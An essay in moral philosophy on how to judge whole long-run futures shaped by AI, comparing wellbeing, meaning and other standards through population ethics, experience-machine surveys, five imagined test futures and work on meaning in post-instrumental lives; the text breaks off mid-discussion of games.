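# Meaning, dignity and stewardship as standards for judging the long-run future with AI

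## What it means to judge a whole future

To judge a whole future is to ask whether everything still to come, taken together, would be good. People judge this by different standards, which are features that make one whole future better or worse than another. Some look at wellbeing, or how well lives go for those who live them. Others ask whether lives have meaning, whether the powerful respect dignity and rights, whether each generation cared for what it inherited, or whether the world is beautiful and varied. Two people using different standards can reach opposite verdicts on the same future.

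For most of history nobody could choose between whole futures, so the disagreement had no practical effect. Advanced AI may change that. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI able to speed up research could compress a century of technological progress into a few years, and that people would then face "consequential and hard-to-reverse decisions, in rapid succession".

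One such decision is who governs. Dictators have always depended on soldiers and officials who might desert them. A loyal automated army and civil service would remove that check, and whoever held power at that moment could keep it for a very long time. Another decision is which digital minds exist and on what terms. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, point to two opposite errors. Owners who treat such minds as ordinary software may leave them far worse off than they could have been, but if a society gives them votes, they may multiply faster than humans and soon control most of what happens. A third decision is how to settle space. The first rounds of settlement would claim nearly all the resources that humanity could ever reach, and Moorhouse and MacAskill think these rounds could come within years or decades if AI drives explosive industrial growth. They may well be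 wrong about the pace, but slower progress would still bring the same decisions, with more time to reconsider them.

Avoiding disaster is too broad a standard for judging a whole future. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a forum essay on the world after artificial general intelligence, grants that people agree more easily on what counts as disaster than on what counts as flourishing, but adds that the range of futures that merely avoid catastrophe is vast. Waiting to ask the inhabitants would not help either, because, as Moorhouse and MacAskill observe, future people could engineer their own preferences, and their children's, until they were thoroughly satisfied with mediocre circumstances. Danaher's *Axiological Futurism* proposes a systematic study of the values that future civilisations might hold, covering both how values are likely to change and how they should change,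 though only the second question bears on whether a future would be good.

### Final and instrumental value

A hospital is good because it makes people healthy, and health may be good because healthy people suffer less. If someone keeps asking why each thing is good, eventually there is no further reason to give. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) uses a similar series of questions to introduce the idea of final value, which is the value something has for its own sake. The things earlier in the series have instrumental value, because they are means to something else.

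Much of what people praise in plans for the future, such as abundance, cheap energy and faster science, is a means to something else. We can judge a policy by what it is useful for, but not a whole future, because nothing comes after it. A standard for whole futures therefore has to identify something of final value. William Frankena's well-known list of candidates, which the encyclopedia reproduces, includes life, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, love, just distribution, freedom and adventure. The encyclopedia notes that the list conspicuously omits wild nature, which a growing number of philosophers consider valuable in itself.

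G. E. Moore, the Cambridge philosopher who did most to put the topic on the modern agenda, suggested testing such a list by imagining each thing existing entirely alone and asking whether its existence would be good. He used a related comparison against hedonism, the theory that only pleasure is good for its own sake. A hedonist must prefer a world containing nothing but pleasure to a world with knowledge, love, beauty and very slightly less pleasure, and Moore found that absurd. But a committed hedonist can accept the result, so the comparison mostly shows people what they already believe.

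A more specific weakness of the isolation test is that it removes a thing's relations to other things, which may be what make it valuable for its own sake. Christine Korsgaard pointed out in 1983 that philosophers had confused two distinctions, one between value as an end and value as a means, and the other between value that comes from a thing's internal properties and value that comes from its relations to other things. In Shelly Kagan's example, the pen with which Lincoln signed the Emancipation Proclamation may be valuable for its own sake because of its history, which isolation would strip away. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, therefore use "final" for value as an end and "intrinsic" for value that depends on internal properties.

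Some philosophers reply that the valuable item is a larger state of affairs, the pen together with its past. *A Distinction in Value* rejects this reply because such states get their value from the things in them. Tucker takes the opposite side in *From an Axiological Standpoint*, arguing that each account of final value he examines either reduces to the old notion of intrinsic value or makes a poor foundation for a theory of value.

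The dispute over whether a thing can be valuable for its own sake because of its history matters less for whole futures than for single objects such as pens, because a whole future contains most of its own history. But it does not contain the past before it. Suppose an ancient forest and a perfect replica planted last week would support exactly the same lives from now on. Whether it matters which one survives depends on whether a thing's origin can make it valuable for its own sake. Anyone who thinks of the present generation as heirs will want to say that it can.

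### Ranking outcomes and forbidding acts

Knowing what is good is not enough to know what to do. Danaher describes moral theories as having two main parts, a theory of what is good or bad and a theory of what is right or wrong. The total view belongs to the first part. It ranks populations by their total wellbeing, but does not by itself determine which ways of increasing that total are permissible.

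Constraints, which belong to the theory of the right, are rules that forbid an act even when it would bring about a better outcome. McNaughton and Rawling (2011), in *Deontological ethics*, give the example of the traditional Catholic prohibition on intentionally killing an innocent person, and report that other defenders of constraints allow exceptions, especially to avert a catastrophe. Course notes from Pomona College on the political philosopher Robert Nozick give the example of a sheriff who can execute one innocent man to stop a riot that will kill ten innocent people. The execution is the better option if outcomes are ranked only by lives saved, but on Nozick's account the man's right not to be killed rules it out.

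The ranking cannot absorb the constraint just by counting killings as very bad outcomes. If killings are outcomes to minimise, a person who can prevent two by committing one ought to commit it. Believers in constraints refuse to do this because they think each person is responsible for her own conduct, not simply for keeping the total number of killings down. Philip Pettit distinguishes promoting a value, by producing more of it, from honouring it, by acting as it demands. Danaher borrows these terms with some reservations.

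The same difficulty arises in judging whole histories. Two futures could be identical from the year 3000 onwards, even though people reached one by general consent and the other by massacre. A ranking based only on the end state rates them equally. A wider ranking can count the massacre as a bad event, but enough later happiness could then outweigh it, which the constraint was supposed to rule out.

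Ranking futures does not commit anyone to bringing about the best one. Moorhouse and MacAskill state that a moral view can assign a value to every outcome without always recommending the best. For instance, someone can consistently think that some future would be the best available and that it would be wrong to force it on people.

Danaher argues that the theory of the good comes first and drives the theory of the right. His evidence is that people who do not believe animals can be harmed will see no direct duties towards them. That seems true, but it shows only that duties depend on facts about who can be harmed, which a believer in constraints can accept, and not that duties follow from a ranking of outcomes. Danaher acknowledges that Kantian philosophers would reverse the order, and he leaves the dispute open.

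### Six standards, several different questions

Of the six standards, wellbeing fits most easily into a ranking of outcomes, but the total view still needs the small further claim that what is good for someone makes the world better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a villain in good health. His health is good for him, but someone might well deny that it is good that he has it.

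Meaning is first a standard for individual lives. Nozick held that people give their lives meaning by shaping them to an overall plan, and Essential Scholars (2022) read his moral constraints as protecting their capacity to do this. A civilisation may have no plan, or one that a single faction made for everybody, so adding up meaningful lives may not capture what people want when they hope that history has a point.

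Dignity and rights concern how individuals should be treated. Kant wrote that rational beings have a dignity "above all price". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that he was addressing how people ought to behave towards such beings, rather than how much value they have. Its argument is that if each rational being had infinite value, a world containing even one of them would already be as good as any world could be, and ours would be the best possible, which Kant denied. Rights similarly govern what others may and may not do to the person who holds them.

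Stewardship is a role with duties. A trustee, for example, manages an estate for someone else and must account to them for it. How well she does her job is separate from how the estate turns out. She may do everything her role requires and still lose the estate to a flood, or she may neglect it for decades and it may survive by luck. Beauty, by contrast, belongs to objects and perhaps to whole worlds, and a landscape can be beautiful without anyone having acted well or badly.

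So using all six standards to judge futures requires an argument. One approach is to count, treating each standard as picking out a desirable condition (a life with meaning, a person whose rights others respect) and calling a future better the more of that condition it contains. This works tolerably for meaning but badly for constraints, for the reason the case of the two killings illustrates.

A more promising approach starts from the fitting-attitude analysis, which holds that something is good for its own sake when it is fitting to value it for its own sake. *A Distinction in Value* attributes much confusion to the belief that the only proper responses to value are preferring it and promoting it. Once we count respect, admiration and gratitude as proper responses too, we can ask whether people today could fittingly welcome a given future, or would have to regret it or be ashamed of it.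 A paradise made possible by a massacre might fail that test even if its later inhabitants are blameless and happy.

The analysis has known problems. If a demon threatens to torture everyone who does not value him for his own sake, people have good reason to value him, but he is still not good. Krister Bykvist raises a different problem, about states of affairs in which nobody exists to respond, such as a world where egrets are happy but no one can welcome their happiness. His objection has some force for futures in which most of the universe is empty. Even where the analysis works, it does not provide amounts, so it cannot be used by itself to determine how much regret a given quantity of happiness would offset.

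A more radical worry is that "a good future" may not mean anything definite. Peter Geach noticed that calling something "a yellow bird" means that it is a bird and that it is yellow, but calling someone "a good singer" does not mean that she is a singer and that she is good. Judith Thomson similarly argued that whatever is good is good in some way, and nothing is "just plain good". Michael Zimmerman answers that Moore never claimed otherwise, because intrinsic goodness is itself a particular way of being good, a moral one. Whoever is right, we can still say that one future is better than another in terms of wellbeing or dignity. Whether those comparisons can be combined into a single verdict is a further, difficult problem.

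### Five test futures

Abstract standards are easier to compare when they meet the same cases. Five imagined futures serve for this, in fixed terms:

1. *Common-sense utopia.* A hundred billion people at any time live in the solar system, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that harms nobody. They choose among many cultures. Bargaining has replaced war, science moves ahead safely, Earth's nature has recovered, and animals and digital minds suffer very little.
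2. *Bliss machines.* All reachable matter has become minds in constant bliss. They have no autonomy, friendship or knowledge.
3. *Managed humanity.* Ten billion people live in comfort. AI systems take every consequential decision for them.
4. *Successor civilisation.* Humans freely stop having children and die out. AI beings with richer lives, knowledge and art than humans ever had settle the galaxies.
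5. *Untouched cosmos.* Ten billion people flourish on Earth and, by law, leave everything beyond it alone.

Moorhouse and MacAskill describe common-sense utopia as the future that an "easygoing" liberal would accept as close to the best, but they argue that it might hide serious flaws. The most obvious is that it may be too small. A galaxy of flourishing lives could be worth billions of times more than anything confined to one solar system, yet people living in the utopia might not feel that anything was missing. Bliss machines is a purer version of their "happiness machines", which enjoy bliss without meaningful autonomy or growth. It also removes friendship and knowledge, which brings it close to the pleasure-only world that Moore thought no clear-headed person could prefer.

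The last three futures were invented for this report, though each resembles others in the literature. Managed humanity could come about without conquest. People could hand over one function after another to systems that perform it better, each time willingly, until they have no influence over anything that matters. The description of managed humanity doesn't specify whether it came about this way, and anyone judging it by whether rights were respected would need to know.

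The free choice in Successor civilisation removes killing and coercion, leaving only the question of whether the replacement is a loss. Moorhouse and MacAskill would not call the replacement extinction, because they reserve that word for an end of humanity that leaves no morally valuable successor. They also mention moral views that give human values special importance, on which a future run by digital beings might lack almost everything worthwhile. The description assumes that the AI beings have experiences, though nobody currently knows what would establish that.

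Untouched cosmos and Managed humanity have the same population, so size is no reason to prefer one over the other. Untouched cosmos is closest to the suggestion that most of the accessible universe should remain an "eternal nature preserve", which Moorhouse and MacAskill attribute to certain environmentalist and suffering-focused perspectives. Someone who thinks a planet of flourishing lives is better than the barren rock it replaces will see the law that keeps the cosmos untouched as an enormous waste.

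## Utility: the amount of wellbeing

The complaint that Untouched cosmos is wasteful comes most naturally from someone who judges a future by how much wellbeing it contains. The argument for that standard has three premises:

1. Only what is good or bad for someone makes a future better or worse.
2. Wellbeing counts equally whenever it occurs and whatever kind of mind has it.
3. Amounts of wellbeing add up, so twice as many equally good lives are twice as good.

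Together these give the total view. If wᵢ is the lifetime wellbeing of individual i, the value of a future containing n individuals is

V = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ

which is the same as the number of individuals multiplied by their average wellbeing. Zero stands for a life that is neither good nor bad for the one who lives it, and a life with more bad in it than good gets a negative number.

Adding up wellbeing requires a common scale for everyone and a weight for suffering relative to happiness, both of which are hard to establish. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) personally estimates that suffering should weigh perhaps four to ten times as much as happiness after allowing for moral uncertainty, though he bases this on draft work.

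### What wellbeing consists of

Philosophers mostly defend one of three accounts of wellbeing. Hedonists think a life goes well to the extent that it feels good. Preference theorists think it goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants. Objective-list theorists think goods such as knowledge, friendship and the appreciation of beauty also improve a life in their own right.

Today the three accounts rarely disagree about how to help people. Money, education and medicine tend to make people feel better, get them more of what they want, and give them time for friends and learning. But Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that this agreement depends on present conditions. Someone who can design minds could build one that is blissful and ignorant, or one that gets everything it wants but feels almost nothing. Acting on the wrong account could then be an enormous mistake. A universe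 of blissful, ignorant minds loses almost everything of value if the objective-list theorists are right. On the hedonist view, such minds are the better use of resources, and a universe of scholars and friends is wasteful.

The best-known objection to hedonism is Nozick's experience machine, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). The machine stimulates your brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend, while you actually float in a tank. A hedonist thinking only of her own good should plug in for life if the experiences are pleasant enough, but Nozick assumed that most people would refuse. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* notes that such a refusal does not by itself refute hedonism, because people can value things that are not good for them. The refusal is evidence against hedonism only if the best explanation for it is that contact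 with reality is good for us.

De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, proposed instead that people dislike leaving the life they have, real or not. He asked students, about 24 in each group, to imagine learning that their whole life so far had been a simulation, and to choose whether to unplug. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, 54 per cent of those told nothing about their real life chose reality. Only 13 per cent did so when told they were really in a maximum-security prison, and 50 per cent when told they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco. The Monaco result is hard for Nozick to explain, since those students could have had both reality and luxury. However, Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, objects that the reversed choice is still biased, now in favour of the simulation, because that is the familiar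 option.

Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, tried to remove the bias altogether. He gave each of his first-year philosophy and marketing students one of seven scenarios. Of the 79 students given Nozick's original, 66 (84 per cent) preferred reality. Other students were asked to advise a stranger who had spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and had enjoyed the machine far more. About 55 per cent of them recommended the machine.

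That is a large change, but this version differs from Nozick's in several ways. *There's No Place Like Home* (Weijers 2019), a later set of slides, attributes 12 percentage points of a 40-point shift to neutralising the status quo, 12 to choosing for a stranger, and 16 to reducing other irrelevant factors. Attachment to the status quo therefore seems to explain some of the refusals but leave many unexplained.

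Boris's options also differ in pleasure, so someone who values both reality and pleasure could recommend the machine simply because it offers much more pleasure. Rowland repeated the survey with 81 people online, stipulating that the two lives would be equally happy, and 73 chose reality for Boris. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the study badly flawed because it didn't let hedonists answer that the lives are equally good. Rowland replies that he asked people to explain their answers, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference. That seems reasonable, but the result still doesn't show how much reality matters, because even someone who is almost sure of hedonism has some reason to choose reality when both lives are equally pleasant.

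People may value reality partly because other people are in it. Weijers found that 42 per cent of 140 online participants thought a more enjoyable machine life would be best for them. Among 101 others, who imagined that their family and friends had already entered their own machines, 68 per cent thought so. Kelly Inglis (2021) asked about a device that would give everybody pure pleasure with no simulated world, which is closer to Bliss machines. Only 5.3 per cent of respondents thought this would be a good future to achieve.

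Hedonists can say that people who answer this way confuse what is good for a person with what is good for others. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer make this point about comparisons between a real life of achievement and an identical simulated one, since real discoveries help other people. But nobody in Bliss machines needs help, so that explanation does not apply there. The surveys are moderately good evidence against hedonism. They don't count against the total view, because it can add up friendship and knowledge as well as pleasure.

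### Whose wellbeing, and when

The second premise rules out counting wellbeing for less merely because it comes later. Even with a discount of 1 per cent a year, one good life today would outweigh about 20,000 equally good lives a thousand years from now, which is very hard to justify to the people living then. We may have good reasons to help those around us first, and MacAskill accepts that there are special obligations to people alive today, but these reasons concern what we should do and don't change how we rank futures.

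Under this premise, a digital being's happiness counts as much as the same amount of human happiness. The premise can't be used to determine which digital beings are happy, or whether they feel anything, and it doesn't guarantee humans an equal share. Moorhouse and MacAskill quote Bertrand Russell's remark that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of love's ecstasy. They suspect he exaggerated, but they think minds unlike ours might reach heights of experience that we cannot. They also cite a survey in which over half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense.

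If the best experiences are this much better than the rest, impartial concern for wellbeing favours whichever minds produce them with the fewest resources. Carl Shulman uses "hedonium" to mean whatever arrangement of matter is most efficient at producing wellbeing on a hedonist version of the total view, and human beings are unlikely to be that arrangement.

### Adding lives together

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) contains the standard objection to the third premise. Suppose that in one future 10 billion people each have wellbeing of 100, for a total of 10¹². In another, 10¹⁵ people each have wellbeing of 0.01, which makes their lives barely worth living. Their total is 10¹³, so on the total view the second future is ten times as good. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion.

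This becomes a practical question when people can design minds. Moorhouse and MacAskill observe that, with fixed resources, the best future on the total view might contain vast numbers of beings who are each comparatively badly off. If a mind at wellbeing level 1 needs a thousandth of the computing power of a mind at level 100, the same computers produce ten times as much total wellbeing by running minds at level 1.

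One way to avoid the conclusion is to count only wellbeing above some positive critical level, and to subtract any shortfall below it. With a critical level of 1, each of the 10¹⁵ people in the second future counts as −0.99. Variable-value views instead combine total and average wellbeing. A simple version multiplies the average by n/(1 + n/10¹⁰), a number that grows with the population but never exceeds 10 billion. Under these rules the two futures score as follows:

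| View | 10 billion people at 100 | 10¹⁵ people at 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total | 10¹² | 10¹³ |
| Critical level of 1 | 9.9 × 10¹¹ | −9.9 × 10¹⁴ |
| Variable value | 5 × 10¹¹ | about 10⁸ |

Both alternatives give the answer most people want here, but both go wrong in other cases. With a critical level of 1, adding a thousand people at 0.5 lowers the value of a future by 500, while adding four people in agony, at −100 each, lowers it by only 404. On this view, creating four tormented people is therefore better than creating a thousand whose lives are worth living. The view also has odd results for short lives. A digital being that runs happily for an hour and then shuts down may never reach the critical level, and Moorhouse and MacAskill note that a future full of such beings could count as worse than nothing.

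On a variable-value view, the worth of a new life depends on people unconnected to it. Whether it would be good to have a child could depend on how many people lived in ancient Egypt and how happy they were. Distant aliens would matter too, and Moorhouse and MacAskill think a vast number of alien civilisations very likely exist. If N beings elsewhere have average wellbeing a, then adding n people at level w changes the overall average by roughly n(w − a)/N. In practice, the variable-value view then becomes a critical-level view whose critical level is the aliens' average wellbeing, and we have no idea what that average is.

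Some philosophers accept the repugnant conclusion instead. They distrust our intuitions about it, because nobody can imagine 10¹⁵ people and because the phrase "barely worth living" suggests misery, although such a life by definition contains more good than bad. Michael Huemer also defends the conclusion with a two-step argument. For example, the first step might raise each of the 10 billion people from 100 to 101 and add 10¹⁵ people at 0.01. Everyone who already existed gains, and the added people are glad to be alive. The second step shares the wellbeing equally and increases it slightly, so that everyone has 0.012. This raises the total and the average and removes the inequality. If both steps are improvements, the final population is better than the original, even though everybody in it has a life barely worth living.

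Anyone who resists this argument has to reject one of its steps or deny that a series of improvements always leads to a better outcome. Critical-level theorists reject the first step, and then have to explain why it is bad to add people who harm nobody and are glad to exist. This looks about as hard as defending the repugnant conclusion itself. The conclusion is a serious objection to the total view, but it would be decisive only if some rival view faced weaker objections.

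### Small, excellent futures

Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that a civilisation starting from Earth could eventually affect about 20 billion galaxies. On the total view, value at that scale is linear in resources, because twice the matter can support roughly twice the wellbeing. An ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would therefore achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value, and an ideal society around a single star would achieve about one part in 10²².

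Linear views imply that we should take extreme gambles. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a guarantee of common-sense utopia with a gamble that offers a 0.001 per cent chance of a near-best future and extinction otherwise. Even if each star system in the near-best future held only as much value as the utopia, the gamble would have about 10¹⁷ times the expected value of the guaranteed utopia. Philosophers call a willingness to take such gambles fanaticism, and many regard it as a reason to reject linear views.

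A bounded value function avoids this by capping how good a future can be. Suppose a future with as much good as x common-sense utopias has value x/(x + 1). One utopia scores 0.5, ten score 0.91, and no future reaches 1, so a small, excellent future can achieve much of the possible value. The gamble is now worth about 0.00001, far less than the guarantee.

A view that puts a ceiling on value is hard to make work. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that there is probably so much life elsewhere that humanity can change the universe's total value only slightly. If the ceiling applies to that total, the curve is almost straight over the range humanity can affect, so the view is linear in practice. To avoid this, the ceiling has to apply to the difference humanity makes.

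One way to account for suffering is to apply the function to the good and the bad separately, then subtract. A civilisation across all 10²² star systems, with a single system's worth of suffering in it, then scores nearly 1 for the good and −0.5 for the bad, so one part in 10²² of suffering removes half its value. Another way is to subtract the suffering first and then apply the function. A million galaxies of misery and a million of happiness then cancel out to zero, the value of extinction. Adding one common-sense utopia raises the value of the whole future to 0.5, which is hard to believe when nothing has changed for the galaxies in misery.

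Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that a small future would be good enough under few plausible views. They consider only views that can rank every pair of prospects and assign each a numerical value, which excludes the views of many people who would defend a small future on other grounds.

### Why lives become replaceable

The total depends on how much wellbeing there is, not who has it. Suppose a digital being has 40 units of wellbeing still to come, and its owner painlessly deletes it and starts another that will have 50. The first being's loss counts in full, but the total still rises by 10. The animal-rights philosopher Tom Regan compared this to caring about what is in a cup and not about the cup.

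Replacing one human with another is usually bad overall because of the grief, fear and abandoned plans it causes. Designers could create digital beings with none of these, and might routinely run one for a single task before shutting it down. Someone who holds the total view can still accept a constraint against killing, but she cannot call the outcome worse if total wellbeing is just as high. The constraint also doesn't apply when one population peacefully gives way to another.

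A critical-level view doesn't help much. It makes replacement less attractive, because each newcomer's wellbeing has to exceed the critical level, but it still allows replacement by sufficiently happy newcomers. To avoid replaceability, one has to hold that some existing things are worth keeping even when something equally good could take their place.

### The five futures

On the total view, the ranking depends mostly on size. Bliss machines and Successor civilisation use the resources of many galaxies, while the other three futures stay within the solar system. For a hedonist, Bliss machines is probably best, since all its matter goes into pleasure and the successors presumably use some of theirs for other things. Bliss machines also does very well on the preference account if the designers gave the minds no desire except for bliss.

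Where objective-list theorists rank Bliss machines depends on how their list works, though they might expect to put it last. If pleasure counts at all by itself, enough of it can make up for the lack of every other good. If the bliss in one star system is worth only a millionth of common-sense utopia, the bliss in 10²² systems is worth 10¹⁶ utopias. To rank Bliss machines below the utopia, they have to say that bliss is worth nothing, or almost nothing, without friendship, knowledge or autonomy. If they say that, Successor civilisation comes first by an enormous margin. The end of humanity is no loss on the total view, because happier beings have taken our place.

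Common-sense utopia has ten times as many people as Managed humanity or Untouched cosmos, so it contains more wellbeing than either if its lives are about as good and as long. Which of the other two ranks higher depends on how well people live in each. Leaving every consequential decision to AI is bad in itself only if autonomy is on the objective list. Otherwise it matters only through its effects, and competent AI managers could well make people happier than they would make themselves.

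Untouched cosmos is a good future in absolute terms, but on the linear view its law prevents all but about one part in 10²³ of the value that was possible. On the bounded function above, Untouched cosmos scores 0.09, common-sense utopia 0.5 and Successor civilisation almost 1. If the function needed only a tenth as much wellbeing to reach each score, Untouched cosmos would score 0.5 and common-sense utopia 0.91.

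## Meaning: whether lives and history have a point

A future of bliss machines may rank first on a hedonist version of the total view even though nobody in it loves anyone, learns anything or makes anything. Many people would call such a future pointless, but they could mean three different things. The inhabitants might feel that their lives have no purpose. Their lives might lack meaning whatever they feel, because they do nothing worth doing. Or human history as a whole might lack significance, because it led to nothing that mattered.

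The feeling of meaning would be the easiest kind of meaning to supply. People often describe a drug trip or a mystical vision as the most meaningful experience of their lives, and the Astral Codex Ten post *Book Review* points out that an advanced civilisation could produce such feelings at will by altering people's brains. If the feeling is good to have, the total view can already count it as part of wellbeing. Meaning is a separate standard only if it involves more than the feeling.

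*The Meaning of Life* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2007, revised 2026) distinguishes meaning *in* life, which individuals can have, from the meaning *of* life, which in the strict sense only the whole species can have. Most recent philosophers have written about individuals, so the work on meaning *in* life is much better developed.

### What makes a life meaningful

The philosopher Susan Wolf (2007), in *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters*, proposes that meaning comes from loving things worthy of love and engaging with them in a positive way. In her shorter version, it arises "when subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness". An assembly-line worker who does useful work but takes no pride in it lacks the attraction, while someone who happily smokes pot all day is attracted to something that doesn't merit it. Wolf also thinks a person must actively affirm a good thing,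 for example by creating, protecting, promoting or honouring it, rather than just approve of it from a distance.

Wolf's main example is Sisyphus, whom the gods condemned to roll a stone uphill forever. The philosopher Richard Taylor imagined the gods taking pity on him and injecting a substance that makes him love rolling stones. Taylor thought this would transform his life for the better. Wolf replies that his work is as futile as before, and that he must now be either deluded about its value or too dulled to notice that it has none. Even if the stone happened to scare vultures away from a nearby village, this would not give his life meaning if he neither knew nor cared, because on her view he has to love the work for what is good about it.

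Wolf's account depends on some things being worth loving whether or not anyone loves them. Subjectivists deny this and hold that a person's life has meaning to the extent that she achieves or cares about whatever matters most to her. They have to either accept that a man who devotes himself to keeping exactly 3,732 hairs on his head is living a meaningful life or explain why he isn't. The dispute matters a great deal once people can redesign their own desires, because if subjectivists are right, engineers could make any future meaningful by giving its inhabitants passions that are easy to satisfy.

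Thaddeus Metz, another leading writer on the subject, summarises his theory in Morioka's collection *Reconsidering Meaning in Life* (2015). On this theory, a life is especially meaningful when someone uses reason in a sophisticated way and directs it towards the fundamental conditions of human existence. *Thad Metz's Fundamentality Theory of Meaning in Life* describes a condition as fundamental to the extent that it explains other conditions. For example, gravity and light are fundamental to the human environment, and character is fundamental to how a particular person lives. Metz intends the theory to capture why morality, knowledge and art seem so central to meaning. It also excludes meaning gained through certain degrading sacrifices.

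Meaning on either account differs from both happiness and morality. Wolf describes spending a depressing hour with her irritable brother in hospital, and staying up all night to sew her daughter a butterfly costume. She doesn't believe that these things are best for her or that she has a duty to do them. A dancer can make her life more meaningful by becoming excellent at dancing, without becoming a better person. Some lives have more meaning than others, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this is compatible with everyone having equal moral standing.

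### Work without achievement

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) asks what would give life meaning if AI development went well and human effort were no longer needed for any practical purpose. In a review with the same title, Hammerton (2024) explains that Bostrom separates two stages. In "shallow redundancy", machines do all the paid work, and in "deep redundancy", they also make most of what people do for themselves pointless. For example, tiny robots could exercise our bodies while we sleep, and brain editing could teach us a new language without study.

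Bostrom considers shallow redundancy a relatively superficial problem. He thinks schools and customs could teach people to live well without jobs, through art, sport, nature, conversation and spiritual practice. He gives historical examples of groups that did something like this.

John Danaher and Sven Nyholm are more worried about the loss of work. They argue that achievement is a large part of what makes work meaningful, and that automation creates "achievement gaps". They think a person's achievement depends on how valuable the result is, how much the person's own actions rather than luck produced it, how much effort and practice it took, and how freely the person took it on. A worker who used to design cars and now services the machines that design them contributes less to the result. Lee Sedol, the Go champion who lost to DeepMind's AlphaGo program in 2016, retired three years later,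 explaining that even the best human player was no longer at the top.

*Workplace automation without achievement gaps* accepts that automation threatens achievement but objects that the idea of a "gap" rests on several ambiguities. *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered* (2025) identifies one of them. Danaher and Nyholm might mean only that automation will remove some opportunities for achievement, which is hard to deny, or that it will leave people with fewer opportunities overall. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, because automation can also create opportunities. A scientist who no longer spends years on routine measurements might achieve more. This argument seems right while there are still valuable things that machines can't do, but it is much less reassuring about a world where there are none.

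### When no effort is needed

The argument that meaning would disappear from such a world has two premises:

1. A life is meaningful only if the person's efforts produce something of value.
2. In a post-instrumental world, no human effort produces anything of value.
3. So no human life in a post-instrumental world is meaningful.

The second premise doesn't follow from the fact that machines do everything useful better. A man who bakes good bread for his neighbours has produced something of value, even if a machine could have baked better. A defender of the premise can add that effort counts only if it leaves the world better than it would otherwise have been, and that the baker's effort doesn't, because his neighbours would have had bread anyway.

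But the first premise then becomes hard to believe. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace worked out natural selection independently, so biology would have had the theory even if one of them had never lived. Yet we still think the discovery added meaning to Darwin's life. The argument therefore seems to rely on two senses of "produce". People in a post-instrumental world still produce things if producing something just means causing it. If it means making a difference that nobody and nothing else would have made, many of the lives we consider most clearly meaningful would not count as meaningful.

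Even so, AI would be unlike a rival scientist, because it could give people a finished theory without any work on their part. Darwin wasn't turning down such an offer. A surgeon who insists on operating by hand when a machine would be safer is putting her patients at risk to give herself something to do. Arena Magazine's *A Solved World* describes Bostrom's most uncomfortable case, which is parenting. If an AI nanny would raise a child better, parents who do it themselves may be putting their own wishes ahead of the child's interests. In cases like these, people who care about the patient or the child have a reason to let the machine do the work.

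The second premise is clearly false for goods that depend on who provides them. A machine might comfort Wolf's brother better than she can, but only she can visit him as his sister. The same goes for keeping a promise, forgiving someone or being an old friend. According to Bayesian Investor's *Deep Utopia* (2024), much of Bostrom's book is about how social relations like these could provide enough purpose. Perhaps a parent's care is also such a good, since the child may have reason to want the parent's love as well as good care.

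Some critics doubt that the post-instrumental condition will ever arrive. The writer Calum Chace observes that solving one problem has always revealed several more. That may continue for a long time, but it helps people only if they are better than machines at solving some of the new problems.

The first premise is also more demanding than most theories of meaning. According to Hammerton, Bostrom accepts that life in his utopia would lack something Metz's theory requires, an orientation towards the good that actually produces value. In Metz's own, more permissive summary, discovering or protecting the fundamental conditions of human life can make a life meaningful, but so can expressing respect or appreciation for them. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Meaning in Life* reports that his theory even covers emotions and affections that respond to reasons, such as liking a work of art.

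Wolf thinks meaning requires more than appreciation. Stephen Macedo's introduction to the book version, *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters* (2010), describes the engagement she has in mind as "productive". But playing the cello is productive engagement with music, and Wolf doesn't require the cellist to be better than a recording. Other philosophers have recently questioned whether meaning requires doing anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Attoe (2024) on being loved as a source of meaning and Scripter (2025) on rest. The first premise mostly appeals to consequentialists, who measure the meaning of a life by the good it does.

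So the argument shows that some important kinds of meaning would become rare in post-instrumental lives, not that such lives would lack meaning altogether. People who cure diseases or free a country are among our best examples of meaningful lives, and nobody could live like that if machines had already ended every disease and tyranny.

### Purpose without need

One remedy Bostrom offers is what he calls artificial purpose, which consists of tasks and challenges that AI would design to make full use of people's abilities. Games are the obvious model, and the philosopher Bernard Suits argued in *The Grasshopper* (1978) that people in a perfect world would have nothing else to do. Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer could carry the ball to the hole, but she accepts rules that forbid this because they make golf possible. Since a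 utopia has no necessary obstacles, everyone who wanted a challenge would have to invent one. Even carpentry and science would become games, played by people who enjoyed the work and didn't need the results. Suits concluded that playing games is the ideal of human existence.

It matters little in games and sports that machines perform better. Climbers know that a helicopter could take them up a mountain, and people kept playing chess after computers overtook them. Astral Codex Ten raises a more serious difficulty. A weightlifting contest would be dull if science could predict from someone's genes and training exactly how much she would ever lift, and if people could choose their bodies, it would be hard even to define an unfair advantage. Players could perhaps agree not to learn the predictions, as they agree to other rules. Bostrom briefly mentions zones where machines would not intervene,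 so that a climber who fell would die. That would restore the danger, but someone would have to decide whether to rescue a falling climber who now wanted help.

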